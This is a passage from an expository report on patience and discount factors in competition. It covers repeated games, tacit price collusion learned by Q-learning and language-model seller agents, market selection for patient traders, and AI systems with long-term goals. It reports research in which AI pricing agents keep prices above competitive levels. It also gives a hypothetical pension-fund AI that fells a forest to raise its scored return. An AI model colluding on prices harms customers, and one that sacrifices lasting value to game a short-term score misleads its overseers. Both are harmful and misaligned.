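| falls more than calculated | unchanged | The agent overestimates the threat from rivals |
| falls more than calculated | shifts towards $5 now | The agent gives less weight to later rewards or looks less far ahead |

Such an experiment would need many more runs than the five per version in the AI-Work tests. Training rates varied so much between markets that reliably detecting a drop of five percentage points would take at least 40 markets for each number of rivals. The cost would depend mainly on the price of running the models, which limited Chiu and colleagues to 128 agents.

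An agent might train more with a few rivals than with none, to stay ahead of them, but less when it has so many that one of them soon matches any improvement. Testing only a monopoly and a crowded market could miss this pattern, so it is as important to test intermediate numbers of rivals as the extremes.

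## Repeated dealings, where patience pays

In a single contest, an agent loses nothing later by taking what it can now. If the same agents meet again and remember what happened, rivals can penalise an agent for what it took earlier, so an agent that values future rewards has a reason to hold back. Patience can also make a saver rich without any dealings with others, but in repeated dealings it helps because rivals respond to past behaviour.

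### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets R = 3. If both defect, each gets P = 1. If only one defects, it gets T = 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, defecting pays more whatever the other agent does, and the discount factor δ makes no difference.

Now suppose the game repeats with no known end, and both agents follow a rule called *grim trigger*: cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. An agent that always cooperates gets 3 in every round. One that defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

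R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ), which gives δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With these payoffs, cooperating is worth at least as much as defecting only if δ is at least 0.5, an effective horizon of two rounds. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14, but at δ = 0.3 the values are 4.3 and 5.4.

Cooperation requires more patience when the punishment for defecting is milder. Under *tit for tat*, each agent copies the other's last move, so a defector can restore cooperation by accepting a payoff of zero for one round. It gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round, which deters it only if the discount factor δ is at least 2/3. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives both thresholds and notes that the discount factor in a program's configuration file therefore determines whether cooperation is an equilibrium.

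A known final round undermines cooperation even between fully patient agents. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both agents defect there. Defecting in the round before then has no later consequences either, so both defect in that round too, and so on back to the start. A random end undermines cooperation less. If the game stops with probability q after each round, the effective discount factor falls from δ to δ(1−q), as with any other hazard.

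Enough patience makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each agent expects the other to defect in every round, both will defect at any δ. Cooperation also depends on memory. In the fish war, users who responded only to the current stock overfished however patient they were.

### Why more sellers need more patience

Suppose n firms sell the same product at the same high price and split a profit of π equally. A firm that undercuts the others slightly takes all of π for one period, after which a price war leaves everyone with nothing. The high price holds if

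(π/n)/(1−δ) ≥ π, which gives δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The effective horizon, 1/(1−δ), must therefore be at least n periods.

| Sellers | Lowest discount factor | Effective horizon in periods | Highest interest rate per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 5 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 10 | 11% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 20 | 5% |

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) explains that an extra rival shrinks each firm's share of future profit and gives an undercutter more customers to win. If market shares differ, the smallest firm is the most tempted to undercut. A firm with a 10% share needs a discount factor of at least 0.9 to keep colluding, even if it has only one rival.

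The threat of new competitors also makes high prices harder to sustain. If there is a 20% chance each period that a newcomer ends the high prices, three firms need a discount factor of at least 0.83 to sustain them, instead of 0.67. Five firms would need a factor of 1, so no firm that discounts future profits would keep to the high price.

These factors apply per period, and automated sellers can make the periods very short. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a firm that changes its prices daily has a daily factor of about 0.9997, which in theory is high enough to sustain cooperation among thousands of sellers. Fast reactions also help sellers cooperate because an undercutter has little time to profit before the others respond. In latency arbitrage, speed only intensified the race.

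### Pricing algorithms that learn to punish

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning programs find such strategies on their own. The programs used *Q-learning*, in which an agent keeps a table of the discounted reward it expects from each action in each situation. Two sellers chose among 15 prices and remembered only the last price each had charged. They couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

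With a discount factor of δ = 0.95, the sellers earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made. If one cut its price, both charged less for a while and then gradually returned to the old price. Collusion remained substantial with three or four sellers.

Lowering δ reduced the extra profit smoothly, from over 80% of the cartel's gain to 16% at δ = 0.35. Up to 12 of those 16 percentage points could come from the coarse list of prices. The decline began well above 0.40, the lowest δ at which grim trigger could support the full monopoly price in this market. Below 0.35, the extra profit rose slightly. Calvano and colleagues think this happens because a lower δ also makes the program overwrite its old estimates faster, which disrupts learning.

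### Traders with a new secret every day

Holden and Subrahmanyam showed that two traders who share the same private information usually rush to use it. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), Q-learning traders received new private information every period, so they always had future profit to protect. They could earn more by all trading cautiously, which kept prices from revealing too much of what they knew.

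In markets with little random trading, two traders with δ = 0.95 achieved about 75% of the cartel's extra profit. They learned to trade aggressively for a period or two after a large price movement and then return to caution. This punishment depended on seeing the previous price, and when the researchers hid that price, the extra profit disappeared. Raising δ from 0.05 to 0.95 increased collusion, as the theory predicts.

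In markets with a lot of random trading, profits were also high, but δ hardly affected them. An aggressive trade sometimes coincided with a burst of random orders and lost heavily. The program then assigned aggressive trading a low estimated value and stopped using it, so the estimate was never corrected. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". The effect grew stronger with more traders, whereas collusion in markets with little random trading weakened once there were more than about four.

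### When patience makes agents more aggressive

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, found the opposite effect of patience in two grid games. In Gathering, two agents collect apples and can temporarily remove each other with a beam, as in Perolat and colleagues' orchard. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt prey and earn more if both are nearby when it is caught. More patient agents, those with higher discount factors, fired the beam more often in Gathering and hunted alone more often in Wolfpack.

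In Gathering, this is probably because firing brings no immediate reward and helps only later, while the rival is away. When apples were very plentiful, even patient agents didn't learn to attack. Leibo and colleagues offer no similar explanation for Wolfpack.

The agents in both games acted only on what they could currently see, so they had no direct way to punish a rival for its past behaviour. Patience increases the value of every delayed reward, including the reward for getting rid of a competitor, so it favours cooperation only if cooperating brings greater rewards later.

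### Language models as sellers

A prompt can specify a language model's discount factor (δ). In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of a small DeepSeek model set prices in nearly the same market that Calvano and colleagues used. The sellers saw past prices but not the demand formula. With δ = 0.95 in both prompts, two sellers settled on an average price of $1.80, 22% above the competitive price of $1.47 and not far below the monopoly price of $1.92. With δ = 0, they charged the competitive price. Each result is an average of ten runs.

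The researchers also tested three to five patient sellers and reported prices 36%, 11% and 3% above $1.47. But the competitive price falls when more sellers enter, so the table shows the competitive price for each number of sellers, calculated with the researchers' demand formula.

| Patient sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
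| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

Three sellers reached the full monopoly price for a market of three. Five sellers never settled on a common price within 1,000 rounds, but even their lowest price was well above the competitive level. The problem was probably coordination rather than impatience, since a discount factor of 0.95 is high enough to sustain collusion among 20 sellers of identical products.

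Other experiments also find that language models respond to what they are told about the future, though not always as theory predicts. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents could give up some of their own payoff to help one another, and could gossip about those who didn't help. Most models cooperated more as their stated discount factor rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.99. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) varied the chance that a repeated prisoner's dilemma would end after each round. When that chance was 75%, Google's Gemini always defected, as theory recommends, while OpenAI's model always cooperated. Mentioning the future in a prompt may therefore trigger a learned habit instead of a calculation.

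### Would it happen in real markets?

The main objection to the Q-learning results is that the learning is too slow. Calvano and colleagues' sellers typically needed about 850,000 periods to settle, and Dou and colleagues' traders needed between 20 million and 50 billion. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that German petrol stations change prices about once an hour. At that rate, 850,000 periods would take 97 years. Part of the delay is unavoidable, because sellers can't learn that undercutting brings punishment while their rivals are still choosing prices at random. Calvano and colleagues reply that their sellers began raising prices long before they settled.

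This objection mostly doesn't apply to language models. Keppo and colleagues' two patient sellers took an average of 195 rounds, or about eight days if prices are set hourly. Language models also avoid the long training that Q-learning needs, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026).

There is stronger reason to doubt collusion when sellers differ from one another. When Keppo and colleagues paired a patient language model with a Q-learning program, the two never reached a stable pattern, and prices stayed 2% to 8% above the competitive level. Giving one language model less information about its rival's prices cut the price increase from 22% to 7%. But when a larger model was paired with a smaller one, the increase was still 21%, with the larger one leading. According to *Algorithmic collusion: A critical review* (2021), a deep-learning program exploited a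 slower Q-learner instead of colluding with it.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) adds that collusion disappears if Q-learning sellers keep experimenting enough, and that learned strategies can fail outside the market they were trained in. There is also little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices. But real pricing software does seem to raise prices in some places. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and co-authors, in which margins rose only where all local competitors had adopted such software.

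Researchers also disagree about whether high prices show collusion. *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*, by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, studied programs that gave no weight to future profits. These programs charged competitive prices when they also worked out what other prices would have earned, but not when they learned only from the price they had charged. Calvano and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious* that programs exploring at random do learn real collusion, with punishments. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that Q-learning firms can also get locked into high prices without any punishment. A high price is therefore weak evidence that the seller is patient.

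### Which discount factor should an owner choose?

An owner can give an agent a discount factor that differs from the owner's. Keppo and colleagues also paired a patient seller with a myopic one. In a typical run, the patient seller charged about $1.65 and the myopic one $1.60. Entering the reported prices into their demand formula gives the agent's profit in each case, in cents per potential customer per round.

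| | Patient rival | Myopic rival |
|---|---|---|
| Patient agent | 33 | 26 |
| Myopic agent | 30 | 22 |

The myopic seller earns more than its patient rival, but it would have earned even more by being patient. In this market, an owner should choose the patient agent whatever the rival does. The differences are small, though, and the figures for the mixed pair come from a single run.

Patience can also win an agent a larger share of a fixed sum. In Ariel Rubinstein's bargaining model of 1982, two agents take turns proposing how to divide a sum, and every rejection costs them a period. Let x be the share that agent 1 gets when it proposes, and y the share that agent 2 gets when it proposes. Each has to offer the other only what waiting is worth, so x = 1 − δ₂y and y = 1 − δ₁x. This gives

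x = (1−δ₂)/(1−δ₁δ₂).

| First mover's discount factor | Share against 0.90 | Share against 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 36% | 21% |
| 0.90 | 53% | 34% |
| 0.95 | 69% | 51% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 84% |

If the opponent's discount factor is 0.90, raising the agent's from 0.90 to 0.95 increases the agent's share as first mover from 53% to 69%. The agents agree at once, so even an impatient owner benefits from the larger share. But if the opponent's owner also chooses 0.95, the agent's share falls back to 51%.

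### Delegation has to be visible and binding

Economists call this use of an agent *strategic delegation*. In a well-known version that Fershtman and Judd worked out in 1987, owners choose their managers' bonuses before the managers compete. Suppose two firms choose how much to produce, and each earns 16 if both managers maximise profit. If one owner also pays a bonus for sales, that owner's manager produces more. The rival manager sees the bonus, expects a lower market price and cuts production.

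| | Owner's profit | Rival owner's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rewards sales | 16 | 16 |
| Only this owner does | 18 | 9 |
| Both do | 11.5 | 11.5 |

These figures assume that the price falls in a straight line as output rises. The owners also face a prisoner's dilemma. If the firms compete by setting prices instead of output, each owner prefers a manager who keeps prices high, because the rival then raises its price too and both owners gain. So the best way to distort an agent's goals depends on how rivals will react.

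Rivals react only to what they can see. If an opponent in Rubinstein's model thinks an agent's discount factor is 0.90 when it is 0.95, the opponent will offer 47% on its turn. The agent expects 66%, so it refuses, and the delay reduces the owner's payoff. The choice must also be binding. A rival has no reason to back down in response to a bonus the owner can secretly cancel the next day.

Software makes both conditions hard to meet. An owner can publish a prompt with δ = 0.95 and edit it a minute later. A discount factor built in through training is harder to change, but rivals can't easily verify it and can rarely infer it precisely from past behaviour. An independent party that held the agent's settings could help with both problems.

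Calvano and colleagues suggest studying a similar game in which firms choose how their programs learn. Dou and colleagues tried this by letting their traders also learn how quickly to overwrite old estimates. The traders settled on fast overwriting, which made each a cruder learner but kept their joint profits high.

### The problem for regulators

The patience that lets two firms maintain a useful partnership also lets them keep prices high. A rule that made pricing agents short-sighted might lower prices, but it could also stop them from building a reputation for quality or honouring informal agreements. The rule would do little to lower the high prices that Dou and colleagues found in noisy markets, because those prices hardly depended on the discount factor δ.

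The law offers customers limited help because, as *Learning to Charge More* notes, high prices that arise without communication are generally lawful. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to using the word "collusion" when there is no agreement or intent. Customers pay the higher price with or without an agreement, but without one a court may have no conspiracy to punish.

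Regulators can instead make undercutting harder to detect. If a rival notices it with probability ρ, Keppo and colleagues' version of the cooperation condition becomes

δ ≥ (T−R) / [(T−R) + ρ(R−P)].

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the discount factor needed to sustain cooperation rises from 0.5 when rivals notice every defection to 0.8 when they notice a quarter of them. Keppo and colleagues see their results on data access as support for the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, a maker of rent-setting software. The case targeted information sharing between competitors. They also suggest that merger reviews check whether a deal would give pricing agents with different planning horizons the same one.

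In theory, hiding prices has little effect on very patient sellers. With a daily discount factor of 0.9997, they could sustain cooperation even if they noticed only one defection in a thousand. With Keppo and colleagues' language models, however, prices fell most of the way to the competitive level when just one of the two sellers lost access to its rival's past prices.

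## Long-run selection for patient agents

Patience can win an agent a better bargain or a rival's cooperation, but it can also help the agent get ahead through saving alone. An agent that spends less of its wealth each year than others do has more to invest the next year. Over a long enough time, an agent that is only slightly more patient than the others can end up owning almost everything. Economists have proved this for several kinds of market, and it is the strongest argument against the idea that competition makes agents short-sighted.

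### The most patient household owns the capital

Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that society would eventually split into patient households that own all the capital and impatient ones that own none. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, confirmed this for the steady state of a simple economy.

Selection for patient households works through the interest rate. A household with discount factor β is content to keep its wealth constant when β(1 + r) = 1, where r is the interest rate. If r is higher, saving earns more than the household requires for waiting, so it saves more. Its savings add to the economy's capital, and r falls as capital becomes more plentiful. The process stops only when the most patient household no longer wants to save more.

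If the most patient household has a discount factor (β) of 0.96, the interest rate settles at 4.2%. A household with a β of 0.95 would need 5.3% to keep its wealth constant. At 4.2% it spends more than its capital earns until it has only its wages. Mitra and Sorger, in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, proved that when households can't borrow, the most patient one owns all the capital after a finite time, wherever the economy starts.

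Newcomers can weaken this result. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, study an economy where new households keep arriving with no wealth. The most patient households may still end up with all the capital, but public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy for capital can let less patient ones keep some. This presumably requires a higher interest rate. At 6%, for example, a household with a β of 0.95 also gains by saving, since 0.95 × 1.06 is slightly more than 1.

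### The survival index

Becker's impatient household keeps its wages, but if it could also sell its future wages, it would eventually have nothing. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, study *complete* markets, where traders can buy and sell claims on every possible future event. Traders can therefore insure against anything, bet on anything and borrow against all their future income. Blume and Easley proved that in these markets, discount factors and beliefs alone determine who survives.

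A repeated coin toss shows why. Before each toss, traders can buy one security that pays $1 if the coin lands heads and another that pays $1 if it lands tails. A trader with logarithmic utility spends a share 1 − β of its wealth and invests the rest. If it thinks heads has probability p, it puts a share p of the investment on heads. When the coin lands heads, its wealth is therefore multiplied by

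βp/q,

where q is the price of the heads security. All traders pay the same price, so q cancels out when we compare two of them. After heads, trader 1's wealth relative to trader 2's changes by a factor of β₁p₁/(β₂p₂). Tails works the same way, with 1 − p in place of p.

Taking logarithms and averaging over the true probabilities π of the outcomes gives each trader a *survival index*:

s = log β − Σ π log(π/p).

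The sum measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth, and it is zero only if they are exactly right. The difference between two traders' indices is the average rate at which the logarithm of their wealth ratio grows. If their beliefs are equally accurate, only patience matters, and the wealth of a trader at 0.96 relative to one at 0.95 grows by a factor of 0.96/0.95 per toss, which compounds to 2.85 over 100 tosses and 188 over 500.

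The next table compares several traders with a rival who has a β of 0.95 and knows that the coin is fair. It assumes that half the tosses land heads.

| β | Believed chance of heads | Survival index | Wealth relative to the rival's after 100 tosses | After 500 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 50% | −0.041 | 2.85 | 188 |
| 0.96 | 55% | −0.046 | 1.7 | 15 |
| 0.96 | 60% | −0.061 | 0.37 | 0.007 |
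| 0.99 | 60% | −0.030 | 8.0 | 33,000 |

The advantage of 0.96 over 0.95 disappears if the more patient trader thinks the coin lands heads about 57% of the time. At 60%, the less patient trader wins. But the last row shows that a sufficiently patient trader can make the same mistake and still come to own nearly everything. The price of the heads security then approaches 60 cents, although it is worth 50. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) points out that prices therefore need not converge to the most accurate beliefs in the market.

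The logarithmic case is easy to calculate, but *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) proves the result for many other utility functions. In a complete market, traders exchange claims until the ratio of their marginal utilities, the value each places on a little extra consumption, depends only on their starting positions, discount factors and beliefs. If trader 1 has the higher index, trader 2's marginal utility grows without limit relative to trader 1's. Trader 1's marginal utility can't fall to zero because total consumption is bounded, so trader 2's must itself grow without limit, which happens only if trader 2's consumption shrinks to zero.

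A trader that vanishes this way because of impatience hasn't made a mistake, since it preferred to consume early and did so. Selection changes who holds the wealth without making any individual trader more patient.

The process is also slow. If the period is a year, a trader at 0.96 who starts with 1% of the wealth needs about 440 years to catch up with one at 0.95 who starts with the other 99%. Luck can also hide the difference. The trader in the third row of the table has the wrong beliefs and is bound to lose eventually, but has a 31% chance of being ahead after 100 tosses and a 13% chance after 500.

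### Where the market selects the wrong trader

Real markets are never complete. Nobody can buy insurance against every event or sell a lifetime's wages in advance, and this can reverse the result.

Suppose traders can put money only into a single fund that returns 5% a year, and they can't bet on its returns. Each trader values consumption c at √c instead of log c. The best plan is to save a share β²(1 + r) of wealth every year, where r is the return the trader expects.

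| β | Expected return | Share of wealth saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | 94.8% |
| 0.96 | 5% | 96.8% |
| 0.95 | 8% | 97.5% |

The optimist in the last row saves the most because it overestimates the fund's returns. After 100 years of 5% returns, it has twice as much money as the more patient trader who is right about the fund. In a complete market, the realistic traders would have offered the optimist bets on high returns and taken its money.

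Pessimists can win as well. According to *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, whether optimism or pessimism leads to more saving depends on the utility function. With logarithmic utility, the expected return wouldn't affect saving. Attitudes to risk and to uneven consumption can therefore decide who survives in an incomplete market, although they don't matter for survival in Blume and Easley's complete markets.

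Incomplete markets are one reason selection for correct beliefs can fail. *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (Blume and Easley, 2010) gives two others: total consumption may grow too quickly, or discount factors and beliefs may be correlated. If they are correlated, the most patient traders may also be the most mistaken. In a fast-growing economy, a trader who expects to be much richer later may see little reason to save now, however patient it is.

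Firms also face the risk of bankruptcy. Blume and Easley's 2008 survey describes a model by Dutta and Radner (1999) in which firms that maximise the discounted value of their dividends almost surely fail in finite time. Such a firm eventually prefers paying out money to adding to its reserves, and a long enough run of losses then ruins it. Firms that follow other rules have a chance of surviving indefinitely, so after a long time practically all the survivors are firms that didn't maximise profits. Selection in this model therefore favours firms that keep more in reserve than their owners' discount factor would justify.

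### A discount rate from evolution

If competition selects for patience, billions of years of natural selection should have produced very patient creatures. *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (Rogers, 1994) offers a reason why selection has not made humans more patient.

Imagine a woman who can give up some benefit now so that her daughter will receive a larger one a generation later, at the same age. The daughter has only a 50% chance of carrying any particular rare gene of her mother's. A gene that encourages this sacrifice therefore spreads only if the daughter's benefit is more than twice the mother's cost. If a generation lasts T years and the population is stable, the yearly rate of return i at which the gene breaks even satisfies

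e^(iT) = 2, which gives i = ln 2 / T.

For Taiwan in 1906, where T was 28.9 years, this comes to 2.4% a year, which corresponds to a yearly discount factor of 0.976 and an effective horizon of about 42 years. Rogers considers the rate close to actual long-term interest rates after inflation.

Over shorter delays, his model predicts more impatience, especially in young adults. He calculates that a 20-year-old woman should discount a benefit that arrives when she is 40 to 53% of its face value, because her fertility will have declined by then and part of the benefit may go to her children.

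Rogers's discount rates hardly changed when he varied life expectancy from about 20 to 80 years, although the hazard formula suggests that people should discount more in dangerous surroundings. In a population of constant size, more births must balance more deaths. Survivors therefore have more children, so a delayed benefit is worth more to them, which almost exactly offsets the lower chance of receiving it.

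The factor of two comes from sexual reproduction. If offspring were exact genetic copies of their parents, the factor would disappear from Rogers's formula, and evolution would favour valuing a descendant's benefit as much as one's own, apart from an adjustment for population growth.

### Why organisations are still impatient

The economist Robin Hanson asks in *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* why companies, cities and religions don't save more. They don't reproduce sexually, some have lasted for centuries, and they too have competed with each other for a long time. Financial returns have long been well above growth rates, so an organisation that cared about the distant future could buy influence over it cheaply.

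Hanson considers three explanations. Genes may still control culture, in which case organisations inherit the human discount rate that Rogers derived. People may be so bad at planning ahead, and so tempted to steal, that organisations have learned not to rely on long-term plans or accumulated resources. Or cultures may learn slowly, and so far have found ways to pursue long-term aims only in a few areas, such as winning religious converts. Hanson leans towards slow learning. As evidence that long-term planning is hard, he notes that projects costing over a billion dollars make up 8% of world production and usually cost more than they are worth.

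A reader replied to Hanson that ageing, not sexual reproduction, explains most discounting, because people would invest in their future selves if they didn't expect to grow old. Rogers's argument seems to need both, because ageing gives a mother a reason to invest in her daughter instead of herself, and sexual reproduction halves the genetic value of doing so.

In *Long Views Are Coming*, Hanson predicts that competition will eventually produce organisations that care about the distant future and can plan for it, and that these will dominate. He calls this a "race to the top" because each organisation gains from learning to plan further ahead, whatever the others do. The main obstacle he sees is accountability. A failed five-year plan can wreck the planner's career, but someone who makes a fifty-year plan may have a comfortable career before anyone finds out that it failed.

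That obstacle may last longer than Hanson hopes. If it takes fifty years to find out whether a plan was good, fifty-year planners go through only two rounds of selection a century, while organisations that plan five years ahead go through twenty and can improve after each one.

### Do those who care about the future inherit it?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a broader version of the argument in a 2013 blog post. People who care about the world a thousand years from now have a reason to gain influence over it that people who care only about their own lives lack. If each generation shapes the next, he reasoned, influence should pass to those who care most about the future. "What natural selection selects for is patience," he wrote. He also thought that people's long-term values are mostly decent, so the future would probably be good.

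Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, turns this into a model and then attacks it. In the model, a group's share x of the population changes at the rate

dx/dt = x(f − f̄),

where f is how fast the group spreads its values and f̄ is the average for the whole population. Suppose 1% of people care about the long-term future and share Christiano's values, and they spread those values at a rate of 1.5, while everyone else has a rate of 1. The 1% grows to about 10% after five units of time and 60% after ten. It eventually approaches 100%.

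Crawford then adds fanatics, such as extreme nationalists, who also care about the distant future. They start at 0.2% but spread their values at a rate of 1.8. Christiano's group now peaks at just over 20% and declines, while the fanatics keep growing. This is a serious problem for the claim that the future will be good, but it is consistent with the claim that patient agents win out, because the fanatics are patient too.

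Another of Crawford's objections does affect patience. People who care about the long run and know how uncertain it is have good reasons to avoid drastic, irreversible steps. Someone who cares only about the next few years may, for example, reshape an institution for personal advantage without hesitation, and the effects may last for generations. Short-sighted people can therefore greatly influence the future without wanting to.

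This resembles preemption. Patient agents gain influence slowly, and a less patient rival may make a permanent change before they have much of it. Crawford doesn't show that this is likely, and the rates in his model are illustrations, not estimates. He concludes that nobody should be confident either way, which seems right for a prediction about the next thousand years. The narrower claim, that wealth tends to pass to those who save more of it, is much better supported.

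### How a race can cure procrastination

Competition can also help an agent whose short-sightedness harms its own interests. An agent with *present bias* gives extra weight to whatever happens right now. *Competition Alleviates Present Bias in Task Completion* (Saraf, Karlin and Morgenstern, 2020) studies two such agents racing to finish a task.

Suppose a task takes $100 worth of effort today, and the effort grows by 20% with each day of delay, up to ten days. A present-biased agent weighs immediate effort 1.5 times as heavily as later effort. Doing the task today feels like $150 worth of effort, while doing it tomorrow seems to take only $120, so the agent waits. Tomorrow it makes the same comparison with higher numbers and waits again. It does the task on the last possible day, when it takes $619 worth of effort.

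Now the agent competes with a rival that has the same bias. The first to finish wins $60, and they split the prize if they tie. If the rival finishes today, the agent can collect $30 by finishing today too. That lowers the perceived cost of finishing today from $150 to $120, the same as waiting, so the agent no longer has a reason to delay. With any larger prize, it strictly prefers to start at once. A prize slightly above $60 can therefore save each agent over $500.

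But the prize doesn't guarantee this. If the agent expects its rival to wait until the last day, it can win by finishing on any earlier day, so the prize gives it no reason to choose today over tomorrow. Both agents may then procrastinate to the end, unless the prize is above about $310. Saraf and colleagues found it surprising that agents can still delay as long as possible even when the reward is very high.

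The race helps because the quickest way to do this task is also the cheapest. A prize for speed can do harm when careful work takes longer. Suppose two agents without bias can each finish a job carefully for $100 or hurriedly for $120. If both work carefully, they split the prize. If one hurries instead, it wins the whole prize and pays $20 more, so once the prize exceeds $40, careful work by both is no longer an equilibrium.

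These results are all theorems, not experiments with people or programs. They assume that a present-biased agent always expects to behave sensibly from tomorrow onwards and never learns otherwise.

### When competition selects for patience

The theorems about patient traders leave out most of what shortens horizons elsewhere. An example with two investment funds can show which of the theorems' assumptions matter. Each fund starts with $100 and earns 6% a year on whatever it keeps. At the start of each year, the patient fund pays its owner 4% of its wealth and the hasty fund pays 5%. Traders with logarithmic utility and discount factors of 0.96 and 0.95 would spend the same shares of their wealth. After 100 years, the patient fund has $572 and the hasty fund has $201.

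The patient fund's advantage depends on secure ownership of what it saves. Suppose 1% of each fund's savings leaks to the other every year, perhaps because each copies some of the other's research. After 100 years, the patient fund has $445 and the hasty one has $287. However long they compete, the patient fund never has more than about 1.64 times as much as the hasty one. With a 5% leak, the limit is 1.10 times. In the fish war, anyone can take what a user leaves behind, so restraint brings no lasting advantage.

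By contrast, a loss that takes the same share of both funds doesn't change their relative size. If a tax took 1% of each fund's savings every year, both would be poorer, but the patient fund would still have 2.85 times as much as the hasty one. Insecurity undermines selection for patience when rivals gain what the patient agent loses, or when savers lose more than spenders.

The patient fund must also survive until its investments pay off. Suppose it can't sell its long-term investments in an emergency, and every year there is a 1% chance of a crisis that bankrupts it, while the hasty fund is safe. The patient fund then has a 37% chance of lasting 100 years. Its average wealth at that point, counting bankruptcies as zero, is about $209, slightly more than the hasty fund's $201. But in 63% of cases, only the hasty fund is left. Shleifer and Vishny described this danger, where clients withdraw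 their money before a sound investment pays off. With a crisis risk of 2% a year, the patient fund's average wealth falls to $76, well below the hasty fund's.

If there are many patient funds and their crises are independent, the survivors' gains can make up for the others' losses, so patience can spread through the population even when most patient funds fail. A crisis that hits all of them at once removes this protection.

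Finally, patient agents win only if competition selects on accumulated wealth, not on early results. Suppose an investor keeps whichever of two funds pays out more. The hasty fund pays $5 in the first year and the patient one $4. The patient fund's yearly payment doesn't overtake the hasty fund's until the 23rd year, and its total payments don't overtake until the 41st. An investor who compared ten years of payments would close the patient fund, much as population-based training drops settings whose benefits appear only after the selection window ends.

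The investor can also solve this without a longer window, by comparing what the funds own. By that measure, the patient fund is already ahead after a year, with $101.76 against $100.70. But the comparison works only if the investor can see what the savings are worth. If the patient fund had put $2 of its savings into research whose value nobody could yet judge, its accounts would show $99.64, and it would look like the worse fund.

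## What this means for AI with long-term goals

An AI with a long-term aim, such as paying pensions in 2070, can lose out just as the patient fund did when its investor judged it on its early payments. "Long-term" can refer to three properties of an AI. It may be able to finish long tasks, it may give full weight to rewards that arrive late in a task, or it may care what happens after the task is over. Competition can strengthen some of these properties and weaken others.

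### One pension fund, three properties

Suppose an AI runs a pension fund on a one-year contract, and several rival AIs want the job. The work includes valuing everything the fund owes and owns, which would take a human team weeks. An AI that loses track of the task after an hour won't get the contract, so competition favours AIs that can finish long tasks.

The AI can also buy an asset that costs the fund £2 million in the first quarter and brings in £3 million in the fourth. Its score is the fund's return during the quarters in which it holds the contract. If it weights all four quarters equally and is sure to keep the contract, it buys the asset. But suppose the trustees compare AIs after every quarter, with a 15% chance each time that they replace this one. The AI then expects only 0.85³ × £3 million, or £1.84 million, to count towards its score. That is less than the asset costs, so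 the AI declines, even though it still weights all four quarters equally. Competition has changed the AI's expected return from waiting, but not its preferences. If a developer trains the next version on scores from such contracts, though, that version may learn to prefer early returns even when it is not at risk of being replaced.

The fund also owns a forest. Felling all of it in December would raise the year's return from 6% to 8% and leave no timber to sell for forty years. An AI that weights the year's four quarters equally but ignores later years would fell the forest, while one that also gives weight to pensioners in 2070 would leave it standing and report the lower return.

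| Property | Example | Likely effect of competition |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing long tasks | Valuing the whole fund | Strengthens it |
| Weighting later rewards within a task | Accepting a loss in the first quarter for a gain in the fourth | Weakens it if trustees compare AIs every quarter |
| Caring about outcomes after the task | Leaving the forest standing | Weakens it if trustees see only returns, but may strengthen it if they inspect the forest |

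These effects are inferences from the theory and from simpler markets, not measurements.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the first property. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% *time horizon* as the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. This measures difficulty, not how far ahead the model plans or how long it runs. Models usually finish several times faster than the expert. A thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a long task has to be a single piece of work, such as debugging a system in which each repair reveals another fault.

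METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). That is about a tenfold increase per year.

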